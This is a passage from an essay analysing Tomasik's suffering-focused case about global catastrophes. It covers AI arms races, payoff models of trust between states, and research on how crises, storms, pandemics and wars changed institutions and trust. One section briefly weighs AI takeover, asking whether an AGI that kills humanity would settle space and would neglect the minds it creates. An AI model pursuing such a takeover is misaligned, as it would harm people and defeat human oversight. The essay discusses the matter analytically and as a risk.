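Tomasik expected AGI to be an even stronger temptation than nuclear weapons because the first state to build it could take over the world. He wrote in a companion essay, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), that racing states would neglect safety to improve their chances of winning. Bostrom had added that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik pointed out that they would also not share advances in making AI more powerful, which would slow them all down. He was unsure which effect was larger.

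Damaged trust could push states into a race that each would prefer to avoid. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states deciding whether to race for superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each side does best if both hold back and races only because it fears that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

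Some invented payoffs show how a catastrophe could tip the balance. Suppose a state gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If $q$ is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is the better choice only if

$$4q > 3q + 2(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be above two thirds. If each side is 75 per cent confident in the other, both hold back. If a pandemic and the accusations that follow it reduce that confidence to 60 per cent, both race, though neither wants anything it didn't want before.

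Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race would itself make war between great powers more likely, because a state that expects to lose may attack first. If they are right, preventing catastrophes is only one way to interrupt the process, and slowing the race could prevent some of these wars.

### What a race does to compromise

Tomasik used "compromise" to mean an arrangement in which groups with different values each get much of what they want, instead of fighting until one side takes everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example involving deep ecologists, who value untouched nature, and animal welfarists, who want wild animals to suffer less. If the two sides are equally strong and the winner gets 100 units of value, each can expect 50 from a fight. But some ways of reducing wild animals' suffering hardly affect what the ecologists care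 about. If both sides agree to use only those, each gets 60 for certain.

People who care mainly about suffering may have even more to gain from negotiation because there are so few of them. If they had a 2 per cent chance of winning outright, they could expect only 2 units from a fight. They might get far more by negotiating. For example, the builders of a space civilisation might agree to avoid *suffering subroutines* (sentient programs that do work inside a larger computer system) wherever painless programs would work almost as well. The winner of a race would not need to make such a deal and might not have taken the time to find out which programs can suffer.

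The argument's link between politics and suffering depends on two assumptions: that painless methods require few extra resources, and that at least one negotiator cares about powerless minds. Two governments could reach an excellent compromise and still agree to ignore those minds completely.

### How much worse a race might make the future

Tomasik guessed that a future shaped by an AGI race might be 10, 50, 100 or even 1,000 per cent worse in expectation than a slow and cautious one. He also considered that history might reach the same result whatever anyone did, for instance because more intelligent descendants would always see the advantages of compromise. He put the chance that people's actions could affect the outcome at "definitely above 33%".

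His examples of individuals changing history include Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped avert an accidental nuclear war, and the American protests of 1982, which may have helped turn Ronald Reagan against nuclear weapons. These examples show that great powers' decisions can depend on a few people, but they don't establish whether a third is the right figure for AGI.

Tomasik did not estimate how much a catastrophe would increase the chance of a race, so his figures don't give a total on their own. Let $p$ be the chance of a race without the catastrophe, $a$ the amount the catastrophe adds to it, and $k$ the extra suffering in a race future as a fraction of the suffering in a cautious one. The catastrophe then increases expected suffering by the fraction

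$$\frac{ak}{1+pk}.$$

Suppose that, if the outcome is open, a catastrophe makes a race 30 percentage points more likely. With a one-in-three chance that the outcome is open, $a$ is 10 points. The 30-point figure is fairly generous, since it would require, for example, a catastrophe that made a great-power war 50 points more likely and a 60 per cent chance that such a war would cause a race that would not otherwise have happened.

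| How much worse a race future is | Added suffering if a race was 20% likely anyway | Added suffering if a race was 80% likely anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| 1,000% | 33% | 11% |

Under Gloor's test from the last section, prevention is worthwhile for someone who cares only about suffering only if the survivors' future would contain roughly 8 to 25 per cent more of it. Tomasik's two lower guesses don't meet even the 8 per cent threshold. The 100 per cent guess barely passes if a race was unlikely to begin with, and only the highest guess passes comfortably.

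Tomasik thought a catastrophe could also worsen the future in ways other than war. Like Beckstead, he thought the present was unusually humane and peaceful, so a society that recovered from a severe setback might well turn out worse. He expected technology to return more reliably than democracy because armed rivals force one another to develop it. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that survivors who eventually settled space would have had to learn to cooperate, which might make them more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that strong rulers or loyalty to one's own group could also stop infighting without producing any concern for outsiders. Either effect would add to the percentages in the table, but he did not estimate its size.

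### Could a catastrophe make people kinder or wiser?

Tomasik thought it important to consider the possible benefits of a disaster too, though the subject is unpleasant. A disaster might make people take the danger of vast suffering more seriously. Many of the people he knew who cared most about suffering had lived through severe trauma or depression, and the First World War made writers more pessimistic about the world's future. But Tomasik also expected frightened and poor people to have less energy to spare for others, especially for remote minds such as sentient programs in a future civilisation. The people he knew are weak evidence that hardship increases concern for suffering, since he would not have met those it had made indifferent.

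Like Beckstead, Tomasik considered whether a catastrophe would give people more time to prepare for dangerous technology. He called the net effect very unclear, because slower growth would also leave people with worse tools for monitoring technology and make them more hostile to one another. The idea that a catastrophe would buy time also conflicts with the main argument, since the same disaster cannot both speed up AGI and delay it. A disaster that left the laboratories intact would be more likely to speed it up. One that destroyed industry might delay it by centuries, but the survivors would then approach AGI with whatever institutions they had rebuilt.

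Perhaps the most attractive possibility is that humanity would unite against a common enemy. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two hostile groups at a summer camp made peace when they had to work together on shared problems. Tomasik suggested that climate change might give governments similar practice before the harder task of cooperating on AGI, and one of his correspondents compared this to vaccination. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War partly for a similar reason.

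But researchers set shared tasks for the boys at the camp, and nobody can do that for great powers. Tomasik observed that wars usually lead to more wars, as the First World War led to the Second, and he generally thought a small harm more likely to lead to further harm than to protect against it. The research on disasters is also divided. Canavan and Ide found support for "disaster diplomacy" as one reason conflict sometimes falls, while Lee and colleagues concluded that its effect between established rivals is narrowly limited. In any case, people can get most of the benefit by working together to prevent a shared danger, without suffering it first.

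Tomasik mentioned two more speculative benefits but gave neither much weight. A rebuilt world would have less oil and metal, and some political scientists think abundant resources encourage authoritarian rule, though others dispute this or argue that the causation runs the other way. A few people believe that more authoritarian governments would enforce safety measures better.

### The reversal of 2015

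In July 2015, Tomasik added a note to the essay saying that he had become less hopeful about the case for pure negative utilitarians. His main reason was that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, have a fairly substantial chance of killing everyone compared with their chance of merely causing mayhem and conflict. Preventing such a disaster would also preserve the possibility that humanity settles space and spreads suffering there. He no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks from anything except AGI.

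The note contains no figures, but the essay quotes the 2008 Oxford survey of experts. The survey's medians show how much the type of danger matters, and the last two columns here are calculated from them.

| Danger before 2100 | Over a billion deaths | Extinction | Extinction as a share of billion-death disasters | Extra suffering needed to justify prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% | 1% |
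| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% | 25% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 50% | 100% |

The last column applies Gloor's test again, assuming that survivors always rebuild. If a fifth of such disasters leave nobody alive, preventing them reduces expected suffering only if the futures that survivors build contain over 25% more suffering than a future without the disaster. If survivors sometimes failed to rebuild, every threshold in the column would be higher.

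Suppose a catastrophe adds 8.3 per cent to expected suffering, as in the earlier example where a race future is twice as bad as a cautious one. Preventing a natural pandemic then easily reduces expected suffering, while preventing a nuclear war falls a little short of doing so and preventing an engineered pandemic falls far short. These comparisons use rough medians from an informal survey, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the differences between the dangers are large enough to take more seriously.

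Tomasik's stated reason therefore supports a narrower conclusion than he drew. On these strictly negative utilitarian grounds, it counts against preventing engineered plagues, but hardly at all against preventing financial collapse, natural pandemics or wars too small to threaten the species. All of these could still damage trust between states.

Tomasik guessed that if humans went extinct, another species would have about a 10 per cent chance of eventually evolving and settling space, partly because intelligence took only about 400 million years to develop from the level of insects and fish. He thought such a species would probably be less compassionate than humans, who are unusual in how much they value compassion. But at 10 per cent, it would have to cause ten times as much suffering as humans to cancel out the expected reduction from human extinction, and he doubted that the difference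 would be so large.

Other writers view prevention more favourably on the basis of much the same chain of events. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* includes a rough estimate that preventing global catastrophes has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction, partly because scarcity or war afterwards could lead to an AI arms race. It argues that these effects are bad by nearly all moral standards, including strongly suffering-focused ones. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, likewise argues that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same work also prevents lesser catastrophes.

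Preventing catastrophes helps only if the benefit outweighs the suffering in the futures that are saved. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* concedes that work targeted at extinction would probably look neutral or unexciting to someone firmly committed to an unusual, strongly suffering-focused moral view. Such a person would also get more from projects chosen to prevent catastrophes short of extinction than from those chosen to prevent extinction.

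### Why extinction caused by AI is different

When Tomasik changed his mind about preventing catastrophes, he made an exception for AGI. Like Gloor, he argued that an AGI that killed everyone would probably still settle space. Preventing an AI takeover therefore doesn't have the drawback that made him give up on preventing plagues, which is that it makes space settlement more likely.

This removes an objection to the work but doesn't show that the work reduces suffering. That depends on whether humans or the AI system would treat powerless minds worse. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that nearly all moral views would prefer settlement guided by human values, since an AI system with arbitrary goals would probably not care about any minds it created as tools. But humans have not cared much about farmed animals either, and Gloor's worry about near misses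 applies to AI systems that people have almost aligned. The exemption is a good reason to judge AI safety work separately, project by project.

### Prevention without shelters

Even in 2013, Tomasik applied his argument only to preventing disasters. He had the same worry about disaster shelters that Althaus and Gloor later expressed, and he extended it to space colonies. Shelters and colonies don't reduce the chaos and hostility that a catastrophe causes, which were his only reason for opposing catastrophes. He added that people who believe they have a refuge may take less care to avoid the disaster, which economists call moral hazard.

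Tomasik allowed for rare exceptions in which a recovery measure also helps keep society stable after a disaster that would not have killed everyone. These exceptions may be more common than he thought. A large grain reserve can feed survivors after a volcanic winter, but it can also prevent a panic over food in the first month and remove a reason to invade a neighbour. A sealed bunker for a few hundred people does almost nothing for public order. On this view, a measure's value depends on how much it reduces panic and conflict among the survivors, and its official label is a poor guide to that.

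### Why nobody should welcome a catastrophe

Tomasik held, as Gloor did later, that suffering-focused people should never support catastrophes, whatever the result of the calculation. Many people care deeply about preventing disasters in their own lifetimes, and he thought acting so drastically against them would be unwise and ineffective. He said suffering-focused people should still oppose catastrophes whenever doing so takes very few resources, and should look for ways to improve the future that others can support too.

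The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) recommends, as a general principle, helping groups with different values when this requires little sacrifice, unless they prove uncooperative. The advice applies even to someone who doesn't care about those groups' values. People who want less suffering in the distant future are a small minority and will need other people's goodwill to achieve it.

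This justification is practical, and someone who believes in individual rights would want a firmer one, since killing people is wrong whether or not it damages a movement's reputation. But the rest of Tomasik's reasoning also gives strong reasons not to welcome disasters. By the survey's medians, four out of five engineered pandemics that kill a billion people would leave survivors, and so would nine out of ten nuclear wars on that scale. The most likely result is therefore a traumatised, hostile world that can still rebuild, which is what he feared in 2013. The disaster would certainly cause death and misery, while its supposed benefit depends on a calculation whose sign Tomasik reversed within about two years.

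### The argument in 2026

Tomasik expected governments to take over AI development, and in his companion essay he predicted that the US military would at some point confiscate the work of a company such as Google or Facebook, unless AI advanced too suddenly, the developers hid, or they moved to a country that would protect them. By late 2026, companies were leading the field openly from within the United States. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

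The government does have some power over AI labs. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* quotes a senior defence official who was ready to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that refuse to cooperate. Tomasik had acknowledged that governments might only "partner closely with Google", which is closer to what happened.

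The change matters because an AI race can now start without a war. Tomasik knew that competition between companies could be dangerous too, and he thought that a race between governments might be better than a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers, who might find compromise impossible. If a catastrophe led two governments to take control of all the leading laboratories, fewer parties would have to agree, and those governments could order a pause. But the takeover could also put frightened generals in control of AI. In 2013 he treated a government race caused by a catastrophe as simply harmful, but it could be better or worse than the race that exists now.

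War has increased the military use of AI. US forces used Palantir's Maven system in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran, according to *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (Heffernan, 2026). But the US rivalry with China is older than that war and has continued without fighting between the two powers. If an AI race is already 80 per cent likely, or already under way, a catastrophe can add little to its probability. It might still make the race more reckless, but Tomasik's figures don't separate how reckless a race is from whether one happens.

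The United States and China also have some cooperation that could be lost. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November their leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US had also just tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

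Rivals reached these agreements without a catastrophe that killed millions, which weakens the idea that only a disaster could bring them together. The agreements are also fragile. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes both leaders as relying heavily on their personal rapport, and a pandemic that each side blamed on the other could easily end that rapport. Tomasik always thought that working directly on cooperation was a better use of effort than preventing catastrophes, because there are fewer steps between the action and the result. Governments now have agreements that such work could strengthen.

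With powerful AI, the aftermath of a catastrophe also depends on whether data centres and chip factories survive. If they did, a government could use existing AI systems to police a hungry population or gain an advantage over weakened rivals within months, long before trust returned. If they were destroyed, AI development might stop for decades, because a trained model is useless without chips, electricity and people who can maintain both, in line with Hanson's account of matched capital. A pandemic, which kills people but leaves machines intact, is more likely to lead to the first outcome, and a large nuclear war to the second.

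## What past disasters did to institutions and values

Beckstead, MacAskill and Tomasik all expected a catastrophe to leave survivors with worse governments or less humane values. Modern society has never collapsed worldwide, but researchers have measured how elections, civil rights, trust and cooperation changed after bank failures, storms, epidemics and wars. The results partly support this expectation. Politics often gets worse after a disaster, though usually not for long. People who live through a war tend to become more loyal to their own side and more hostile to its enemies, without becoming less cooperative overall.

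### Financial crises and the far right

Financial crises kill few people directly, but their political effects are unusually well documented. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 developed countries between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of 103 banking crises. From 1919 on, far-right parties won about 6 per cent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 per cent in the five years after it. The far left made no comparable gain. After allowing for economic growth, inflation and lasting differences between countries, the far right's gain was 4.9 percentage points.

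Governing also became harder. In crises since the Second World War, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by 4.4 percentage points, and on average at least one more party entered parliament. Over the whole period since 1919, the number of general strikes, riots and large demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year to just under 3.

Hardship alone doesn't seem to explain this. Ordinary recessions had little or no political effect, and slumps without a banking crisis had much weaker effects even when they were deeper than the typical banking-crisis recession. Perhaps voters see a banking collapse as somebody's fault. If so, an engineered plague might do more political damage than a volcanic winter that killed as many people.

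The far right's share of the vote is an imperfect measure of damage to institutions. Since 1945, most of the gains have gone to populist parties such as the UK Independence Party, which compete in elections and leave office when they lose. Between the wars, the far right also included the Nazis, who won 18.3 per cent of the vote in 1930 and over 40 per cent in March 1933. The average effect of interwar crises on the far right's vote share is about as large as that of later crises, but the estimate relies partly on Germany and Italy and is too uncertain to rule out zero.

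Funke and colleagues also found that the effects fade. The far right's gains were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after eight years, and almost every measure had returned to its pre-crisis level within ten. This is good news for most countries, but Germans could not vote the Nazis out after 1933.

A temporary setback can do permanent damage if institutions become fixed while it lasts. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that whoever holds power makes their rule permanent. The chance of this happening during a ten-year setback is then

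$$1-0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, the chance over ten years would be about 1 per cent. Both yearly figures are invented. For most of history the true yearly chance was probably close to zero, so a recovery within ten years was usually soon enough. Advanced AI could make that chance much higher.

### Storms and emergency powers

Cause and effect are easier to separate with storms than with banking crises, because a country's politics can cause a banking crisis but not a storm. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, studied 47 island states from 1950 to 2020, because a large storm can hit most of a small island's population at once. They measured democracy with the Polity2 score, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). In the year after a major storm, the score was about 0.7 points lower than it would otherwise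 have been, or roughly 3.5 per cent of the scale. When they measured storms by wind speed, air pressure and distance travelled over land, the fall was 4.25 per cent. They found no such effect in coastal or landlocked countries, where a storm rarely affects the whole nation.

They explain the fall as a kind of bargain. After a storm, people may revolt if the government doesn't help them. The government provides relief to remove that threat and uses the emergency to tighten its control. Their historical example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than a month in 1930 when a hurricane killed 2,000 people in the capital. Trujillo organised prompt relief, and the congress suspended constitutional guarantees. Martial law lasted until 1934, by which time Trujillo had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

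Foreign aid may help fund the turn to autocracy after storms. In Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations*, Rahman says the damage to democracy was associated with disaster aid, which governments can spend largely as they like. General development aid had a positive effect on democracy, because donors often tie it to promises of democratic reform.

The storm result is less solid than its precision suggests. Without adjustments, the islands' average democracy score was almost the same in the year after a storm (4.72) as in other years (4.68). The fall appears only after allowing for each country's usual score and long-term trend, so it depends on those adjustments being right. An average fall of 0.7 points could mean that many governments became slightly more repressive or that a few became much more so, and the second would be more worrying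 for the long term.

Some disasters have weakened autocrats. Rahman and colleagues cite Brückner and Ciccone (2011), who found that democracy scores in sub-Saharan Africa rose after poor rains reduced people's incomes. Rahman and colleagues also mention earthquakes and floods that led to protests in Nicaragua and contributed to the fall of its dictator, Anastasio Somoza. A disaster may leave a ruler with too much power or none, depending on how well the ruler handles it. Whether the change improves the country's institutions depends on what they were like before.

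The risk to democracies seems to grow when disasters recur. Researchers at IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, found that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, about the same increase as when populists take power. They attribute this mainly to emergency measures, which can be hard to reverse and can make people used to limits on their freedom. The effect was strongest in states with little capacity to deal with public grievances. If a country would otherwise have had a 4 per cent chance of backsliding, a 1.5-fold increase would raise it to 6 per cent, so most democracies would still avoid it.

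### COVID-19 and democratic standards

COVID-19 gave nearly every government a reason to use emergency powers at the same time. The V-Dem Institute (2020), a Swedish research group that measures democracy, scored each country from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, then combined the scores into an index. The areas of most concern were media freedom, limits on legislatures, and abusive or discriminatory enforcement. *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell, Grahn and colleagues, 2020) found that after four months, most democracies had committed no violations or only minor ones.

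A year later, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) found that violations across 144 countries had tended to come early and then decline, though they stayed high on average in the Middle East and North Africa and in Asia and the Pacific. This fits the idea that a shock does the most harm where institutions are already weak.

Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues (2020), in *Worth the Sacrifice?*, found no relationship between these violations and COVID-19 death rates, and concluded that better public health could not justify the violations. The result also suggests that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how far a government will go in committing them. But it comes from the first months of the pandemic, and COVID-19 killed well under 1 per cent of the world's people. A disease that killed a tenth of them would give governments a stronger reason to suspend normal rules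 and a better excuse for keeping them suspended.

### The 1918 influenza and trust

Laws can return to normal sooner than attitudes. In *Epidemics and Trust*, Aassve, Alfani and colleagues looked for lasting effects on trust from the 1918 influenza, which killed between 50 and 100 million people. Nobody surveyed trust at the time, so they used a survey that has asked Americans for decades whether most people can be trusted. Parents pass some of their attitudes on to their children, so the answers of immigrants' descendants may partly reflect how trusting people were in the countries their families left.

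Aassve and colleagues compared Americans whose ancestors emigrated before the epidemic with those whose ancestors emigrated after it, for 18 countries of origin. For each additional influenza death per 1,000 people in the country of origin, trust fell by 1.4 percentage points among descendants of the later emigrants, relative to descendants of the earlier ones. The effect was stronger, at 2.2 points, for countries that stayed neutral in the First World War. They suggest this is because newspapers in those countries were free to report how bad the epidemic was, while wartime censors elsewhere hid it.

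Aassve and colleagues attribute the loss of trust to fear of other people and to the failure of health services. In rural Kentucky, the Red Cross reported that sick people were starving because their healthy neighbours were too frightened to go near them. If this explanation is right, a competent response could prevent some of the damage. Aassve and colleagues cite a study of Ebola outbreaks in which effective public action may have increased trust in the authorities.

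The method is ingenious but very indirect. The researchers had to use each respondent's year of birth to guess when the family emigrated, assuming 25 years between generations. The main comparison uses only 36 trust estimates, two for each of the 18 countries. The researchers got similar results when they changed the dating rules, and they allowed for changes in the number of emigrants, but the strict immigration quotas that the United States imposed in the 1920s may also have changed what kind of people came from each country. The study is a reason to think that an epidemic can reduce trust for generations, but the figure of 1.4 points deserves little weight.

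### War, loyalty and hostility

Early research linked war to slightly more cooperation, although war seems even more likely than disease to destroy it. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed 16 studies that compared people who had experienced more wartime violence with people who had experienced less. Those who had experienced more later scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of cooperation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

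Three of the studies were done in Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians. In a survey of over 10,000 households, people whose families had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote. In another study, people chose how to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Victims of violence were 23 points less likely to choose selfishly if the partner came from their own village, with no comparable effect if the partner came from a distant village. In the third, young street footballers who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and also received more yellow and red cards.

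Across all the experimental games, exposure to war increased people's cooperation with their own group by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The increase towards outsiders was only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Bauer and colleagues therefore warned that war might strengthen local communities while hardening the divisions between them. Only four game results in their analysis measured behaviour towards outsiders, too few to settle the question.

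*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025) covers a much larger sample of 172 studies from over 50 countries. Its results weaken the optimistic finding and strengthen the warning.

| Outcome after wartime violence | Bauer and colleagues (16 studies) | Barceló (172 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Joining local groups | Up by 0.11–0.12 standard deviations | Up, but perhaps by less than published studies suggest |
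| Voting | Little or no change | No consistent change |
| Trust in people generally | No change | No consistent change |
| Attitude to one's own group | More generous in games | Stronger identification and more trust |
| Attitude to outsiders | No clear change in games | More hostility, fear and distrust towards wartime enemies |

Violence can make the same person less trusting and more politically active. FREE Policy Briefs (2025), a series by economists who study Eastern Europe, describes research in Kosovo that found both effects. High turnout at meetings is therefore a poor sign of reconciliation, since people may be organising against each other.

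Whom people count as outsiders also matters. In Tajikistan's civil war, neighbours often fought neighbours. More than a decade later, researchers there paired people with an anonymous villager. Those who had suffered more violence trusted their partner less, especially where the opposing sides lived close together. But the same people were more likely to join local groups, whose members they could choose.

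One of Barceló's results counts against the fear that a catastrophe would make a whole culture less open-minded. People who had lived through a war showed little sign of becoming more authoritarian or more hostile to uninvolved groups. They were hostile mainly to the former enemy, and that hostility did not noticeably weaken with time. This supports Tomasik's concern about distrust between rivals more than Beckstead's broader concern about the loss of tolerance. After a nuclear war, the survivors on each side might be generous to one another but remain bitter enemies of the other side for decades.

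### The institutions built after 1945

The Second World War is the most important counterexample to the claim that catastrophes damage institutions. It killed roughly 3 per cent of the world's people, and within a few years governments had created more international institutions than ever before. They founded the United Nations in 1945 and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a convention against genocide in 1948. In 1951, France and West Germany agreed with four neighbours to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which later grew into the European Union. France and Germany, which had fought three wars in 70 years, have not fought each other since.

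A catastrophe can persuade people to build better institutions, as the horrors of the Second World War plainly helped to do. But the First World War had also killed millions and convinced many people that such a war must never happen again. Governments responded by creating the League of Nations, which the United States never joined and which failed to prevent an even worse war 20 years later. Two cases are too few to show which outcome is more typical.

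Circumstances after 1945 were also unusually favourable. The United States came out of the war richer than before, with its cities and factories intact, and could pay for much of western Europe's recovery. Officials had begun planning the new institutions during the war. Dictatorships had lost, and the winners could occupy West Germany and Japan and impose democracy there. But the war's effect on institutions depended on the occupying power, and eastern Europe, which the Soviet Union occupied, had one-party rule for more than 40 years.

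Good institutions can follow a catastrophe if a strong, fairly humane power survives and chooses to build them. If the Axis powers had won the Second World War, it would probably be the standard example of how catastrophes ruin values.

### Collapses that freed people

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp argues that for most of history people often gained when their institutions failed, contrary to the assumption so far that they lose something. Kemp calls societies built on domination "Goliaths". In these societies, a small elite controls food, labour and weapons, while ordinary people pay taxes, are forced to work and fight in wars they did not choose. When such a state fell, many of its subjects could keep more of their harvest or move out of its reach. Skeletons suggest, for example, that people grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell, which usually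 means they ate better or were ill less often.

Taller skeletons don't prove that the fall of the state made people healthier, because wars and epidemics had also reduced the population, leaving more land and meat for each survivor. The people who died in the upheaval did not benefit. But Kemp's argument is a useful correction to histories that treat the loss of palaces and armies as a loss for everyone, because the collapse of institutions is harmful only to the extent that they were doing more good than harm.

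This makes the argument compatible with that of Beckstead, who feared losing institutions he thought were unusually good by historical standards. Although a farmer might do better without an empire that took a third of the crop, a modern city dweller would be worse off without the state that keeps the water clean and guards the nuclear weapons.

Kemp himself expects a modern global collapse to be much worse than the old ones. Elites in the past fought to keep their power with swords or muskets, but some now have nuclear weapons. Most people in ancient empires could farm or forage without the state, while most people today have specialised jobs and depend on worldwide supply networks. The climate changes that helped bring down past societies were mostly regional and often amounted to about one degree, but today's warming is global and could reach about three degrees. People would also have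 nowhere to flee if every state failed at once.

The first two points are hard to dispute, although the one or two billion subsistence farmers Rodriguez counted are an important exception to the second. Both points are better reasons to expect more deaths than to expect worse government afterwards. A community that survived without a state might be as free as Kemp's ancient farmers, but it might also need protection from whoever still had weapons, which Kemp thinks is one way Goliaths begin.

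### How long states last

Kemp also compiled the Mortality of States dataset, which records when hundreds of premodern states began and ended. Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues (2023) used it in *The vulnerability of aging states* and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply during roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions may gradually weaken a state.

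*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011), an earlier study, found instead that an empire's risk of collapse was about the same at any age. The newer study deserves more weight because it uses far more cases, but it covers many kinds of state, not only empires, so the two results do not directly conflict.

If states do weaken with age, disasters may get some of the blame for failures that were already coming. A drought that a young state would survive could destroy an old one. To measure the drought's effect, a historian would need to know how long the state would have lasted without it.

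These datasets also treat very different endings alike. A state may end because a neighbour conquers it or a new dynasty takes over, and its subjects may hardly notice. It may also end with cities emptying and writing disappearing. Lifespans therefore show that no premodern state was permanent, but not whether the next one was better or worse. The data also stop before the rise of modern democracy and industry, so they can't show how durable either is.

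### A worldwide catastrophe lies outside the data

None of these disasters killed much more than 5 per cent of humanity, and most killed far fewer, so it is not safe to extend the results to a catastrophe that kills a tenth or more. If each influenza death per 1,000 people lowered trust by 1.4 percentage points, a plague that killed 100 in every 1,000 would lower it by 140 points, which is impossible. The relationship must flatten out or change direction at some death rate, but nobody knows which.

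The places that recovered also had help. British and UN troops came to Sierra Leone, other countries helped negotiate its peace, and foreign investment supported years of economic growth. Island states receive food and money after storms, though some rulers misuse this aid. In a worldwide catastrophe, most potential helpers would be in trouble themselves and would have less time to object if a neighbouring government cancelled an election.

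The research on war is also limited, as Bauer and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares people within the same society who suffered different amounts of violence. It can't measure what the war did to the society as a whole. If a war made everyone in a country equally hostile to foreigners, these studies would find no effect. Even within a country, the least cooperative people may have been more likely to die or leave, which would make it look as if war had made the survivors more cooperative.

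Written history can be biased in the other direction. Before modern times, most people who could write worked for courts, temples or churches, and they had the most to lose when a state fell. They described the collapse in detail, while farmers who stopped paying taxes left little behind except their houses and bones. After a modern collapse, the historical record would depend partly on who controlled the archives and the means of publishing. A regime that had used the disaster to take power would probably claim to have saved everyone.

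## Whether democracy and humane values would return after a global collapse

The disasters that researchers have measured left most of humanity alive and most governments in place. For anything much larger, people have to reason from geography, long-run history and guesswork. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) reasons this way about one scenario, in which a country that is losing the race to build superintelligent AI starts a war out of fear. The war escalates until the nuclear powers have exploded a large share of their weapons over cities. Soot from the fires blocks sunlight, crops fail, and the world's population quickly falls below 1 billion.

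*Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, leaving roughly 3 billion alive. This is a very bad outcome even by the standards of nuclear winter research, and another team of modellers expects less soot and milder effects. A smaller disaster would leave more governments in place, so the more severe scenario is a hard test of whether good institutions would return.

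OscarD asks whether democracy and humane values would return after a collapse because the answer affects whether sabotaging a rival's AI project is worth the risk. Sabotage might buy time for safety research but also make nuclear war more likely, and weighing the two requires some idea of how much lasting damage the war would do. Beckstead and MacAskill both expect the survivors to have worse institutions and values. After examining each of their reasons, OscarD thinks a democratic recovery is quite likely, but mainly concludes that nobody should be confident either way.

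### Which democracies would survive

Beckstead feared that a catastrophe might hit open societies hardest. OscarD thinks a nuclear winter would probably hit them least, because the the places it would affect least are unusually democratic. These are Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa. They are far from the likely targets, the surrounding ocean keeps them warmer, and several of them export food. The United States and Europe would be major targets, but China, Russia, the Middle East and much of Africa would suffer about as badly.

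OscarD drew up this list partly by asking AI chatbots, but published research mostly agrees with it. According to the review *No Place to Hide?*, Boyd and Wilson's study of islands as refuges from nuclear winter gave Australia, New Zealand and Iceland the best prospects. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands would have plenty of food but not the industry to keep a modern society running without trade. The review also adds Argentina and Brazil to the places best able to cope with a loss of sunlight, and describes Uruguay favorably.

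Life in these refuges would still be hard. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) cites models in which New Zealand cools by up to 5 °C and its crop yields fall by 8 to 61 per cent. OscarD considers fishing an advantage of living by the sea, but *No Place to Hide?* lists heavy reliance on it as a weakness because catches would fall in most waters. Australia's alliance with the United States might make it a target. The review also warns that much of the work favouring Australia and New Zealand comes from a small group of researchers who focus on those two countries.

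Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay together have about 100 million people, a little over 1 per cent of humanity. If all of them survived a catastrophe that left a billion people alive worldwide, they would make up 10 per cent of the survivors. That supports OscarD's point, but the other 90 per cent would still live elsewhere.

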